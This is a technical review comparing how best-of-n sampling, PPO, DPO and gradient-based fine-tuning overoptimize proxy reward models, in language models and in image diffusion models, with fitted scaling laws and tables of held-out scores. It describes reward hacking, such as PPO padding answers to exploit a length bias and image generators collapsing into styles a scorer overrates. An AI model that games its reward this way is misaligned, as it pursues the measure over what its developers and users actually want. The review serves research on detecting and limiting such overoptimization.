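One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a small proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. Gold reward varies this irregularly for a single question, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

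### The two laws and their turning points

Gao and colleagues describe gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a generator, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so d behaves like a distance. The formulas that fit best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Each method has its own a and b. Roughly, a is the rate at which gold reward first rises, and b determines how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses.

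We find the peak of each formula by setting its derivative to zero. For best-of-n this gives a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

The values of a and b in this table are illustrative, not fitted to any experiment.

| Method | a | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
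|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6 nats | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning, slower start | 0.5 | 0.15 | 10.3 | 106 nats | 1.55 |

Best-of-n would need about 1,400 samples to reach its peak. With a = 1 for both methods, reinforcement learning has the higher gold reward at every KL, which is not what Gao and colleagues observed. The last row is closer to their result. At 6 nats, reinforcement learning has gained about 0.9 while best-of-n has gained 1.25, but reinforcement learning eventually peaks higher.

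The KL at which reinforcement learning peaks is also very sensitive to the fit. Lowering b by a quarter in the first two rows moves the best-of-n peak from 6 to 11 nats and the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 to 106. A modest improvement in the proxy, or a modest error in estimating b, can therefore change the KL of the reinforcement-learning peak several-fold.

The best-of-n law is better supported than the law for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The law for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because one version with a finite slope extrapolated worse and another needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward, although it grew roughly in proportion to d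 for both methods.

Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so gold reward peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the proxy, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons made it much better. The size of the generator mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

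The reinforcement-learning law also gives a rough estimate of how much retraining the proxy would help. Suppose a developer collects new labels and trains a new proxy k times, optimizing the policy over a distance of d/k each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, gold reward at d is b·d·log k higher than with a single proxy, and it peaks at k times the distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

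### The same runs on two different axes

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both while the answers were improving and while they were getting worse. For best-of-n, doubling the number of samples adds at most about 0.7 nats of KL. In the PPO runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the updates roughly quadrupled it.

Noise in PPO's gradient estimates could explain some of this, but it was probably not the main cause. Random errors alone would make KL grow only in proportion to the number of updates, and the faster growth suggests that PPO kept moving the generator in a consistent direction.

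Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare optimizers, because a change can add a lot of KL without affecting the reward. If the reference model begins one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly" and training makes it begin every answer that way, KL increases by about 6.9 nats, more than from taking the best of 1,000 samples, yet quality may hardly change. A small change in the right place can also greatly affect behavior while adding little KL.

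Plotting gold reward against proxy reward brings the curves much closer together, but some differences remain. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. A developer who could stop at the peak would therefore get better answers from reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n is a useful baseline because it chooses answers only by their proxy reward. Its winners with a given score are therefore as good, on average, as all the reference model's answers to the same prompt with that score. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, could teach the model to write answers that score 2 on the proxy but are much worse than the reference model's rare answers with that score. The two curves are similar, which suggests that PPO did little of this in these experiments. PPO may have peaked higher because it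 can produce good answers that the reference model almost never writes, but Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A KL penalty would change the comparison, because in the one set of runs where Gao and colleagues used it, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward the same. Before gold reward peaks, a penalized run would therefore have less gold reward than an unpenalized one at equal proxy reward. The penalty affected gold reward the way stopping early would, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

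Random errors in the proxy cannot produce a turning point by themselves, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions centered on zero. Then

E[gold | proxy] = proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward, however high the score. Such noise makes the proxy overstate the gains, but it never makes gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues think gold reward fell in their experiments mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy had been trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

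### A replication with noisy labels and ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the comparison with openly available models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and PPO for 3,000 steps. Both methods reproduced the general pattern of gold reward rising and then falling.

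With accurate labels, though, they had trouble seeing any overoptimization by best-of-n, which they attribute to the limited number of samples. They then used noisy labels to make the overoptimization visible.

Their KL values for the two methods are also on different scales. For best-of-n they used the usual formula, but for PPO they estimated KL as the average of ½(log π/π_ref)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this estimate is at least half the square of the true KL. If they applied it to whole answers, the value of 150 at which they cut off their graphs would correspond to a true KL of at most about 17 nats. If they applied it to single tokens and added the results, the distortion would be smaller. Either way, the graphs don't show how many times more KL PPO used than best-of-n.

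Coste and colleagues mainly set out to test ensembles. They trained five copies of each proxy, differing only in random seed, and combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. An answer that exploits an error in one copy should score well under the mean but badly under the other two methods.

With noisy labels, best-of-n still overoptimized the mean score, but not the lowest score or the variance-penalized score. Using either of those two scores reduced overoptimization in PPO, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably lower performance. When PPO trained against a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward.

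So 3,000 steps of PPO appear to put more optimization pressure on a proxy than choosing among 12,500 samples does. Because the optimizers went different distances, we can't infer from this which loses more quality at the same proxy reward, and Coste and colleagues do not make that comparison.

Ensembles also did not consistently help one optimizer more than the other. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, answers chosen with the variance-penalized score beat answers chosen with a single proxy in 58.2% of comparisons under best-of-n and 63.0% under PPO. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figures were 73.8% under best-of-n and 63.1% under PPO.

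When Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n against each of the five 44-million-parameter proxies separately, the proxy with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. A difference between two optimizers on one proxy could therefore be peculiar to that proxy, so a fair comparison needs several proxies.

The optimizers also failed in different ways. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the model trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right airport and then repeatedly called it "a major hub". Best-of-n gave a short answer that included an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. Coste and colleagues show only a few such examples, but these suggest that PPO exploited the proxies' bias toward long answers more than best-of-n did.

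The growing disagreement among the five proxies shows that PPO moved toward their errors. When PPO trained against their mean score with accurate labels, the variance among them almost tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5 times, but it grew by only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty.

### The same law without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement-learning law to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

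loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) ) − β log( π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ) ) ]

DPO uses the usual loss for a reward model, with the reward replaced by β log(π/π_ref). A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. Training uses gradients of the probabilities of existing answers. DPO is not a pathwise method, because it doesn't generate answers during training or differentiate a reward model.

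Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers used its win rates in place of gold reward in the law. We call this a held-out reward because people, rather than GPT-4, had labelled the training data.

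Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. When β allowed large changes, the models did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the law did. The difference between the two laws' formulas may therefore be weaker evidence of a difference between the optimizers than it appears, at least over the range of KL in these runs.

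Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL at the same β and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model was less affected. The two results are consistent because in DPO the language model is also the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize.

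### Experiments with newer models

More recent studies use larger and better models but mostly aim to improve the reward model, so they provide little evidence about differences between optimizers. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, used proxies based on Llama 3.1 8B to choose among answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the held-out score on 300 prompts. With the new proxy, this score kept rising over the whole range of KL in the best-of-n test.

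Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a proxy that sums a small number of non-negative features and accounts for its own uncertainty. In their test, best-of-n overoptimized an ordinary 2-billion-parameter proxy as KL increased, but did not overoptimize theirs. They ran PPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the experiments don't compare the two optimizers on the same proxy.

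Their PPO results are final scores, so they don't show when quality peaked. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 8B before and after training, and on average preferred the trained model's answers 51% of the time and the original's 31%. A second model trained against the same reward rose from 44.9% to 52.4% accuracy on a test of instruction-following, but fell from 72.5% to 60.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Whether PPO had passed its turning point therefore depends on which held-out measure we use.

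*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) comes closer to the original design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It fits one law to both best-of-n and a method that reweights the reference model's outputs toward high proxy reward. The best evidence on PPO and best-of-n against the same proxies still comes from Gao and colleagues and from Coste and colleagues.

### Reward gradients in text generation

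No published study seems to have added a pathwise optimizer to this design and tracked its gold reward alongside those of PPO and best-of-n. The closest work backpropagates a reward model's gradient through an approximation of token selection.

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) replaces the policy gradient in language-model training with backpropagation through Gumbel-softmax sampling. A token can be sampled by adding random Gumbel noise to each candidate's log-probability and picking the largest result. Gumbel-softmax replaces the picking step with a smooth function that gives most of the weight to the largest and a little to the others, so a gradient can pass through. One version of GRADE scores the actual token but uses the gradient of the smooth blend. Nel aims to avoid the high variance of policy gradients, a goal that concerns how fast proxy reward rises rather than quality at the same proxy reward.

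Tejaswi and colleagues do report a held-out score, given to the finished answers by a separate judge with 72 billion parameters. They used diffusion language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which start from a row of blanks and fill in a few tokens at each step. Before each step, their method adjusts the model's probabilities for the remaining blanks by following the reward model's gradient, usually three times. Like Lin and Zhang's method, it steers individual answers without changing the model's weights.

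They compared this guidance with best-of-4 on prompts from three benchmarks. Both methods generated four answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. Each cell of the table gives the proxy reward, then the judge's score, for a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is.

| Prompts from | Best-of-4, temperature 0.7 | Gradient guidance, temperature 0.1 | Gradient guidance, temperature 0.7 |
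|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 2.99; 4.15 | 3.07; 4.22 | 3.91; 4.25 |
| JudgeBench | 1.65; 3.91 | 1.73; 3.94 | 2.44; 3.98 |
| RM-Bench | 5.11; 4.02 | 4.90; 4.06 | 5.70; 4.04 |

The first two columns of scores compare the methods at nearly the same proxy reward, with differences of at most 0.21. The judge scored the guided answers slightly higher on all three sets of prompts, by 0.03 to 0.07, so the gradient did not lead to worse answers than sampling at similar proxy reward. However, the difference in temperature could explain such small gaps, and best-of-4 is very light optimization, at most about 0.6 nats. On RM-Bench, raising the temperature increased the guided answers' proxy reward by 0.8 while the judge's score stayed about the same.

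Averaged over three sizes of reward model, the judge's score improved up to three or four gradient steps per denoising step and collapsed beyond four. Tejaswi and colleagues interpret the collapse as overoptimization. That fits the results on the RewardBench 2 prompts, where proxy reward kept rising until roughly the fifth step. On the other two prompt sets, proxy reward also fell after three or four steps, so the optimizer was failing to raise even the proxy reward, perhaps because the approximate gradient had become unreliable. They did not run best-of-n with enough samples to find its turning point.

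Tejaswi and colleagues also trained the models' weights on guided answers and compared this method with diffu-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion language models. After the same number of training steps, their method's proxy reward was higher by up to 0.90 points, or 70%. Measured in actual time, their method raised the proxy reward faster in only one of four settings, because computing the reward model's gradient is slow. They measured only the proxy reward in these comparisons, so it is unknown whether the faster method also reached its turning point sooner.

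## Image-model experiments scored by other reward models

Fine-tuning an image generator by backpropagation raises the proxy reward far faster than reinforcement learning does, by reported factors of 25 to over 200. It is much less clear whether backpropagation also does more harm at the same proxy reward, because the published comparisons disagree and the most detailed table of results isn't enough to tell which method is worse.

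These image experiments have no gold reward. Researchers train the generator on one reward model and score its images with others, usually chosen from the same four. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the caption. It is a small network trained on 176,000 human ratings, and its input comes from CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The other three, HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2), PickScore and ImageReward, score an image together with its caption. HPSv2 was trained on about 800,000 human choices between images, and PickScore on comparisons by users of a web app between images they had generated there.

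### How much faster the proxy rises

The three best-known speed-up factors count different things.

| Comparison | Proxy reward | Reported factor | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT against DDPO | Aesthetic score | Over 200 | Reward evaluations |
| DRaFT-LV against ReFL | HPSv2 | About 2 | Updates |
| AlignProp against DDPO | HPSv2 and others | 25 | Training samples; also GPU time on HPSv2 |

In the first comparison, the reinforcement-learning method DDPO needed 50,000 reward evaluations to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4. If the factor of 200 applies at that score, DRaFT reached it with fewer than 250 images, or about 60 updates of four images each. Clark and colleagues do not convert the factor into GPU time. They took the DDPO curve from Black and colleagues, who reran their experiment because the original code had a bug.

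DRaFT-LV and ReFL both use pathwise gradients, so the factor of 2 in updates comes from a less noisy estimate of the same kind of gradient. The factor shrinks to about 1.8 in GPU time, because each DRaFT-LV update takes about 10% more computation. DRaFT-LV also scores three versions of every image where ReFL scores one, so it needs 1.5 times as many reward evaluations as ReFL even with half as many updates.

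Prabhudesai and colleagues timed AlignProp and DDPO on the same four GPUs with the same batch size. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes and DDPO in about 23 hours, a factor closer to 29 than 25. The generator scored 2.74 before training. After 100 epochs (rounds of generating images and updating the model), it scored 3.30 with AlignProp and 2.87 with DDPO. The rise from 2.74 to 2.8 was therefore about a tenth of AlignProp's gain over the 100 epochs and nearly half of DDPO's.

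Batch size may explain part of the gap between 25 and 200. A pathwise gradient is fairly precise with a few images, so large batches waste reward evaluations. Clark and colleagues used four images per update, while Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same batch size for AlignProp as for DDPO.

The two groups also disagree about which form of backpropagation works best. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, backpropagating through only the last step brought HPSv2 to 0.347 after 10,000 updates, and backpropagating through all 50 steps brought it to 0.303. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose scale is ten times larger, found that backpropagating through one step reached only 2.91 after 100 epochs, while ten steps reached 3.14 and a random number of steps reached 3.30. Switching to a sampler that adds noise at every step cut their result to 2.97, although Clark and colleagues had found that this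 hardly mattered. It is therefore risky to apply a speed-up factor from one implementation and its settings to backpropagation in general.

AlignProp also scored higher than DDPO on captions that were not used in training. Its aesthetic score rose by 3.07 points on new animals and 3.21 on the training animals, while DDPO's rose by 1.18 and 1.45. This rules out simple memorization of the training captions, but both sets were scored with the same model, so the comparison can't reveal that model's errors.

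### Training on one scorer and testing on another

Clark and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore with DRaFT-1 and scored its images with HPSv2. The average HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.288, a little under a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly, which raised it to 0.347. When they used DRaFT-LV instead, training on HPSv2 raised the score further, to 0.354, but training on PickScore did not (0.287). Held-out reward was still above its starting value after 10,000 updates, though the final scores don't show whether it had been higher earlier.

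They also trained DRaFT-LV on HPSv2, scored the images with PickScore, and compared three ways of restraining the optimizer: stopping early, adding a KL penalty computed at the last denoising step, and scaling down the learned weight change after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Scaling down the weight change gave the best trade-off between the two scores.

That result complicates every matched-proxy comparison, because the proxy reward does not determine the held-out reward even for a single run of a single optimizer. Stopping early gives an earlier model from the training run, while shrinking the weight change gives a model on the straight line between the original and final weights. Two such models can have the same HPSv2 score and different PickScores.

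Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named this kind of test *cross-reward generalization* in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* and used it to compare reinforcement learning with backpropagation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three proxies and plotted a second scorer's rating against the proxy reward, so each graph compares the methods at equal proxy reward. The second scorer was ImageReward for models trained on the aesthetic score, PickScore for models trained on HPSv2, and HPSv2 for models trained on PickScore. They published the curves without a table of values and ran each method with a single random seed.

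Zhang and colleagues compared AlignProp, DDPO, and their own policy-gradient method, TDPO. At the same proxy reward, TDPO had the highest held-out reward in all three pairings. The same was true for eight animals that were not in the training captions. Zhang and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning in general as less prone to overoptimization than backpropagation, though it needs more samples.

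Their own results give a reason to doubt that the kind of gradient is responsible. They ran two versions of DDPO, each generating 256 images per epoch. One made two updates per epoch, and the other made 100 with a learning rate a third as large. The 100-update version raised the proxy reward faster, but its held-out reward was worse at the same proxy reward. Both versions use score-function gradients, so the difference must come from how often and how far they updated the model. The step size of their optimizer, AdamW, depends mainly on the learning rate, so the 100-update version could move the weights roughly 17 times as far in an epoch. Each of its updates also averaged over a fiftieth as much data, which made the gradient noisier. A gap between DDPO and AlignProp might also be due to such settings.

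Faster training did not always come with more overoptimization. TDPO also made 100 updates per epoch and raised the proxy faster than either version of DDPO, yet it did better on the second scorer. It trains a small network to predict the final reward from the noisy image at every denoising step, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewards that fit the step-by-step generation process. A simpler possible explanation is that subtracting the prediction made the policy gradients less noisy, which is a standard use of this technique.

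Resetting that small network's active neurons every ten epochs reduced overoptimization further, and did more than a KL penalty. Resetting the inactive neurons instead made overoptimization worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the active neurons had overfitted to early training data, and that inactive ones limit how closely the network can follow an imperfect reward.

They also compared images at nearly equal aesthetic scores, about 7.0, and found that the two established methods had different faults. AlignProp gave every animal the same painted style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the caption was "shark" or "fish". This fits the prediction from reward score matching that backpropagation would tend to exploit a scorer's errors about style and texture, while reinforcement learning would tend to exploit its errors about content. The comparison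 covers only a small sample of images from one run of each method.

### Alignment and diversity as the score rises

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, used caption-aware scorers such as ImageReward and HPSv2 to detect semantic collapse, in which images stop matching their captions. They separately measured diversity collapse, in which images come to resemble one another, by the average distance between pairs of images, using LPIPS and DreamSim, two neural networks that estimate how different two images look. In their example of a DRaFT-1 run, the animals gradually turned into abstract textures and the backgrounds grew alike while the aesthetic score kept rising.

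Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with ReFL, DRaFT, DDPO and their own method, SQDF, using three random seeds. ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but the alignment and diversity of their images fell sharply. DDPO stopped at a lower aesthetic score and lost diversity quickly. Part of the difference in final scores comes from the number of updates. DDPO had 500 and the other methods had 2,000, because Kang and colleagues gave DDPO the same running time as SQDF, about 34 hours. DDPO's rapid loss of diversity is harder to explain this way, since they plotted diversity against the aesthetic score rather than time.

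On these graphs, backpropagation looks worse than reinforcement learning for alignment but no worse for diversity. A developer who cared only about alignment could therefore rank the methods differently from one who cared only about diversity.

SQDF itself suggests that the reward's gradient does not have to cause this damage. It uses pathwise gradients, like DRaFT and ReFL, but kept alignment and diversity higher at the same aesthetic score. When all the methods trained on HPSv2 for 500 updates each, SQDF again did best at equal proxy reward. It differs from DRaFT in several ways:

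- It updates one denoising step at a time and uses a separate fast model to predict the finished image from there.
- It includes a KL penalty at each step.
- It gives less weight to noisier steps. On the aesthetic task the weight falls by 10% per step, so a step halfway through the 50-step chain counts for less than a tenth as much as the last one.
- It trains partly on stored images from earlier in the run.

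The KL penalty alone does not account for SQDF's advantage. Kang and colleagues added the penalty to DRaFT and DDPO, varied its strength for all three methods, and plotted aesthetic scores against alignment and diversity. SQDF had the best trade-off over most of the range. This is a fairer test than penalizing only SQDF, although SQDF still had its other additions.

Without the lower weight on noisy steps, the aesthetic score rose more slowly at first but ended higher, while alignment and diversity fell markedly. The bias in gradients taken at noisy steps may explain this drop.

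Kang and colleagues conclude that the stored images preserve diversity, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing the images raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered DreamSim diversity from 0.58 to 0.56. Diversity falls as the aesthetic score rises for every method they tested, so the stored images may preserve diversity only by slowing the optimizer down. Removing the fast prediction model fits the same pattern, since it lowered the score to 7.10 and raised diversity to 0.62.

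### Alignment lost per point of aesthetic score

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind reward score matching, report enough numbers for a rough calculation in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal captions and three random seeds. The table gives each score's mean, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column divides the change in ImageReward by the gain in aesthetic score.

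| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) | ImageReward change per aesthetic point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.01) | |
| DDPO | 6.83 (0.16) | 0.27 (1.01) | 0.48 (0.05) | −0.44 |
| TDPO | 6.78 (0.28) | 0.51 (0.47) | 0.39 (0.10) | −0.28 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 (0.22) | 0.19 (0.64) | 0.46 (0.04) | −0.39 |
| DAV | 8.04 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.21) | 0.53 (0.03) | +0.02 |
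| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 (0.04) | 1.13 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.01) | +0.14 |

DDPO lost 0.63 points of ImageReward while gaining 1.43 points of aesthetic score, and DRaFT lost 0.71 while gaining 1.82. Per point of aesthetic score gained, DDPO lost 0.44 points of ImageReward and DRaFT lost 0.39. If ImageReward fell at a constant rate as the aesthetic score rose, the two methods would have nearly the same ImageReward at the same aesthetic score, with DRaFT very slightly ahead. DRaFT also lost slightly less diversity per point of aesthetic score, 0.10 compared with DDPO's 0.12.

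Results vary too much between seeds to rank DDPO and DRaFT. With three seeds, the standard error of the mean ImageReward is about 0.58 for DDPO and 0.37 for DRaFT. Within one standard error, the loss per point ranges from 0.03 to 0.85 for DDPO and from 0.19 to 0.59 for DRaFT. The data are compatible with a large difference in either direction, but they count against the view that backpropagation is always far worse at the same score.

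The choice of checkpoints also affects the comparison. For DDPO and DRaFT, Lee and colleagues reported the last checkpoint before overoptimization, so the table leaves out the collapse that followed. Choosing both checkpoints by how damaged the images were also tends to make the damage look similar. At those checkpoints, DRaFT's aesthetic score was 0.39 higher than DDPO's, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. This is only weak evidence that the turning point comes at a higher proxy reward with backpropagation, because it depends on a judgment about when each run began to collapse.

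The order could well be reversed in training time. DDPO trained for 500 epochs and DRaFT for 100, so DRaFT reached its last usable checkpoint within 100 epochs, while DDPO may have taken several times as many. A developer who checked both models every 50 epochs would have more chances to stop DDPO in time.

The table shows TDPO at its 100th epoch. It kept more alignment than DDPO at almost the same aesthetic score, as Zhang and colleagues had found, but it lost more diversity. TDPO's results vary widely, so neither difference is reliable.

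Lee and colleagues' method, DAV, searches for high-scoring images, then trains the generator to imitate them. The search uses the reward's gradient when there is one. DAV reached the highest aesthetic score of the fine-tuned models, and its ImageReward score stayed about where it started. The DAV and SQDF results show that a method can use the reward's gradient and reach an aesthetic score of about 8 while avoiding most of the damage seen with DRaFT.

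Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction in which each method measures divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes a divergence averaged over the generator's own images, so the generator is penalized little for ignoring some kinds of good image. Imitation minimizes a divergence averaged over the images found by the search, so the generator is penalized heavily if it can't produce one of them. When they dropped the search and only gave more weight to the generator's better samples, the aesthetic score didn't rise, so the search was essential to DAV's gains. These tests don't isolate how much imitation contributes to preserving alignment and diversity.

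The five people who wrote the SQDF paper all worked on DAV too, so the two sets of results for DDPO and DRaFT are not fully independent. In both papers, the researchers set out to show that existing methods overoptimize, so they had little reason to tune those methods for the best held-out reward.

### What human judges preferred

Human judgments are a held-out test that does not depend on another reward model. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained with HPSv2 as the reward, then asked people which of two images had better quality and which matched the caption better. They collected 500 responses to each question. The table shows how often people chose AlignProp's image.

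| AlignProp against | Better quality | Better match to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion before training | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

AlignProp had a much higher proxy reward than DDPO, and people preferred its images, so backpropagation had improved the images by human standards at that level of optimization. A comparison at equal proxy reward would have been more informative about overoptimization, because a developer could also have trained DDPO for longer.

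The quality results also suggest that DDPO may not have improved quality at all. AlignProp beat DDPO 3.2 percentage points more often than it beat the original generator. This difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it may well be chance. But if DDPO had clearly improved quality, AlignProp should have beaten DDPO less often than it beat the original generator.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from human raters that backpropagation can overoptimize a reward model. Jena and colleagues trained two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, with DRaFT-1 on PickScore and HPSv2. They then generated images with a mixture of the original and fine-tuned models, giving the original more weight in the early, noisy steps and the fine-tuned model more weight toward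 the end. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people rated the mixture's images as more varied and of higher quality than those from DRaFT alone, and the images matched their captions equally well. DRaFT alone had the higher proxy reward, so its last gains in score came with lower quality. Jena and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and a policy-gradient run might have shown the same effect.

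Using the original model for the early steps restored much of the variety, so fine-tuning must have caused much of the lost variety by changing how the model behaves in those steps, even though DRaFT-1 computes its gradient only at the last step.

### Why a loss of diversity is not always a loss of quality

Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that a generator produces only a narrow set of images, and they prove that this is inevitable if training only maximizes expected reward. Expected reward is an average over the images the generator produces, so moving probability from any other image to the highest-scoring one raises it. The generator with the highest expected reward for a given caption therefore produces that one image every time.

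Suppose a generator can make two images for a caption, with rewards of 3.0 and 3.1, and initially makes each half the time. Without a penalty, it maximizes reward by always making the second image, even though the two are almost equally good. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the optimal generator makes the second image exp(0.1/λ) times as often as the first. That is 73% of the time at λ = 0.1 and about 52% at λ = 1.

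Reinforcement learning and backpropagation maximize the same expected reward, so the proof applies to both and does not show which one collapses sooner. It also holds for a perfect reward model. If the reward model always gave an image's true quality, full optimization would still remove all variety, and every image would be as good as possible. A fall in diversity therefore does not show that the generator is exploiting errors in the reward model.

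Jena and colleagues therefore reject Clark and colleagues' view that collapse is a sign of deficiencies in the reward model. Clark and colleagues had tried to prevent collapse by randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic classifier's units during training, but the images still collapsed. The proof explains this result, because averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward with its own best image. The two views are compatible, since optimization causes the collapse and the reward model's errors determine whether the resulting image is good.

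Diversity measures also have problems. The popular Fréchet inception distance compares the average position and spread of two sets of images in a neural network's feature space, so it increases if fine-tuning makes every image brighter without changing their variety. Jena and colleagues propose comparing only the spread along each main direction of variation, which ignores a uniform shift. Average distances between pairs of images, which the SQDF and DAV studies use, also ignore a uniform shift in principle, but they depend on which pairs are averaged. The DAV table pools images from all captions, so measured diversity falls if every animal gets the same background, even if each caption still yields varied poses.

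Some loss of variety may be what people want. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that training photographs often cut off their subjects or show them from odd angles, while users usually prefer a centered subject in focus. A generator that learns this preference will produce better but less varied images. Held-out quality and diversity should therefore be measured separately, and only a fall in quality counts as overoptimization in the sense used for language models.

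### Errors that scorers share

A second scorer detects overoptimization only if its errors differ from the proxy's. Suppose fine-tuning raises the proxy score by 1.0, of which 0.2 is better quality, 0.3 is an error common to both scorers and 0.5 is an error of the proxy alone. The second score then rises by 0.5, more than twice the true improvement. If further training lowers quality by 0.2 and increases the common error by 0.3, the second score rises by another 0.1 while the images get worse. A graph of the second score would therefore peak after quality does, or not peak at all.

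HPSv2 and PickScore are likely to share errors because their developers fine-tuned the same pretrained network, OpenCLIP-H, on human choices between generated images. The choices came from different people and captions, which reduces the overlap, but both scorers inherit the same basic representation of images. Two of Zhang and colleagues' three pairings and both of Clark and colleagues' tests used one of these scorers to test a model trained on the other. Clark and colleagues found that training on either scorer made images less varied and less photorealistic. If neither scorer penalizes that change, neither can reveal it in a model trained on the other.

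Shared features could also bias the comparison between optimizers. Backpropagation uses gradients that pass through the internal features of the reward model being optimized. If it exploits features of the shared network more than reinforcement learning does, a closely related scorer would partly reward those exploits, and backpropagation would look less prone to overoptimization than it is. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two optimizers with related and unrelated scorers at equal proxy reward.

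Pairing the aesthetic score with ImageReward avoids some of this overlap, but the aesthetic predictor doesn't use the caption, so it can't penalize a picture of a shark for turning into a pretty meadow. A fall in ImageReward then partly reflects a poorer match to the caption, which the proxy never measured. That is still harmful and still counts as overoptimization, but it may not be informative about a proxy that does use the caption. The DAV table and half of the SQDF graphs come from this setting. They measure how far each optimizer drifts when the reward doesn't account for the caption, which may depend more on the size and noise of its updates than on how well it finds errors in the scorer.

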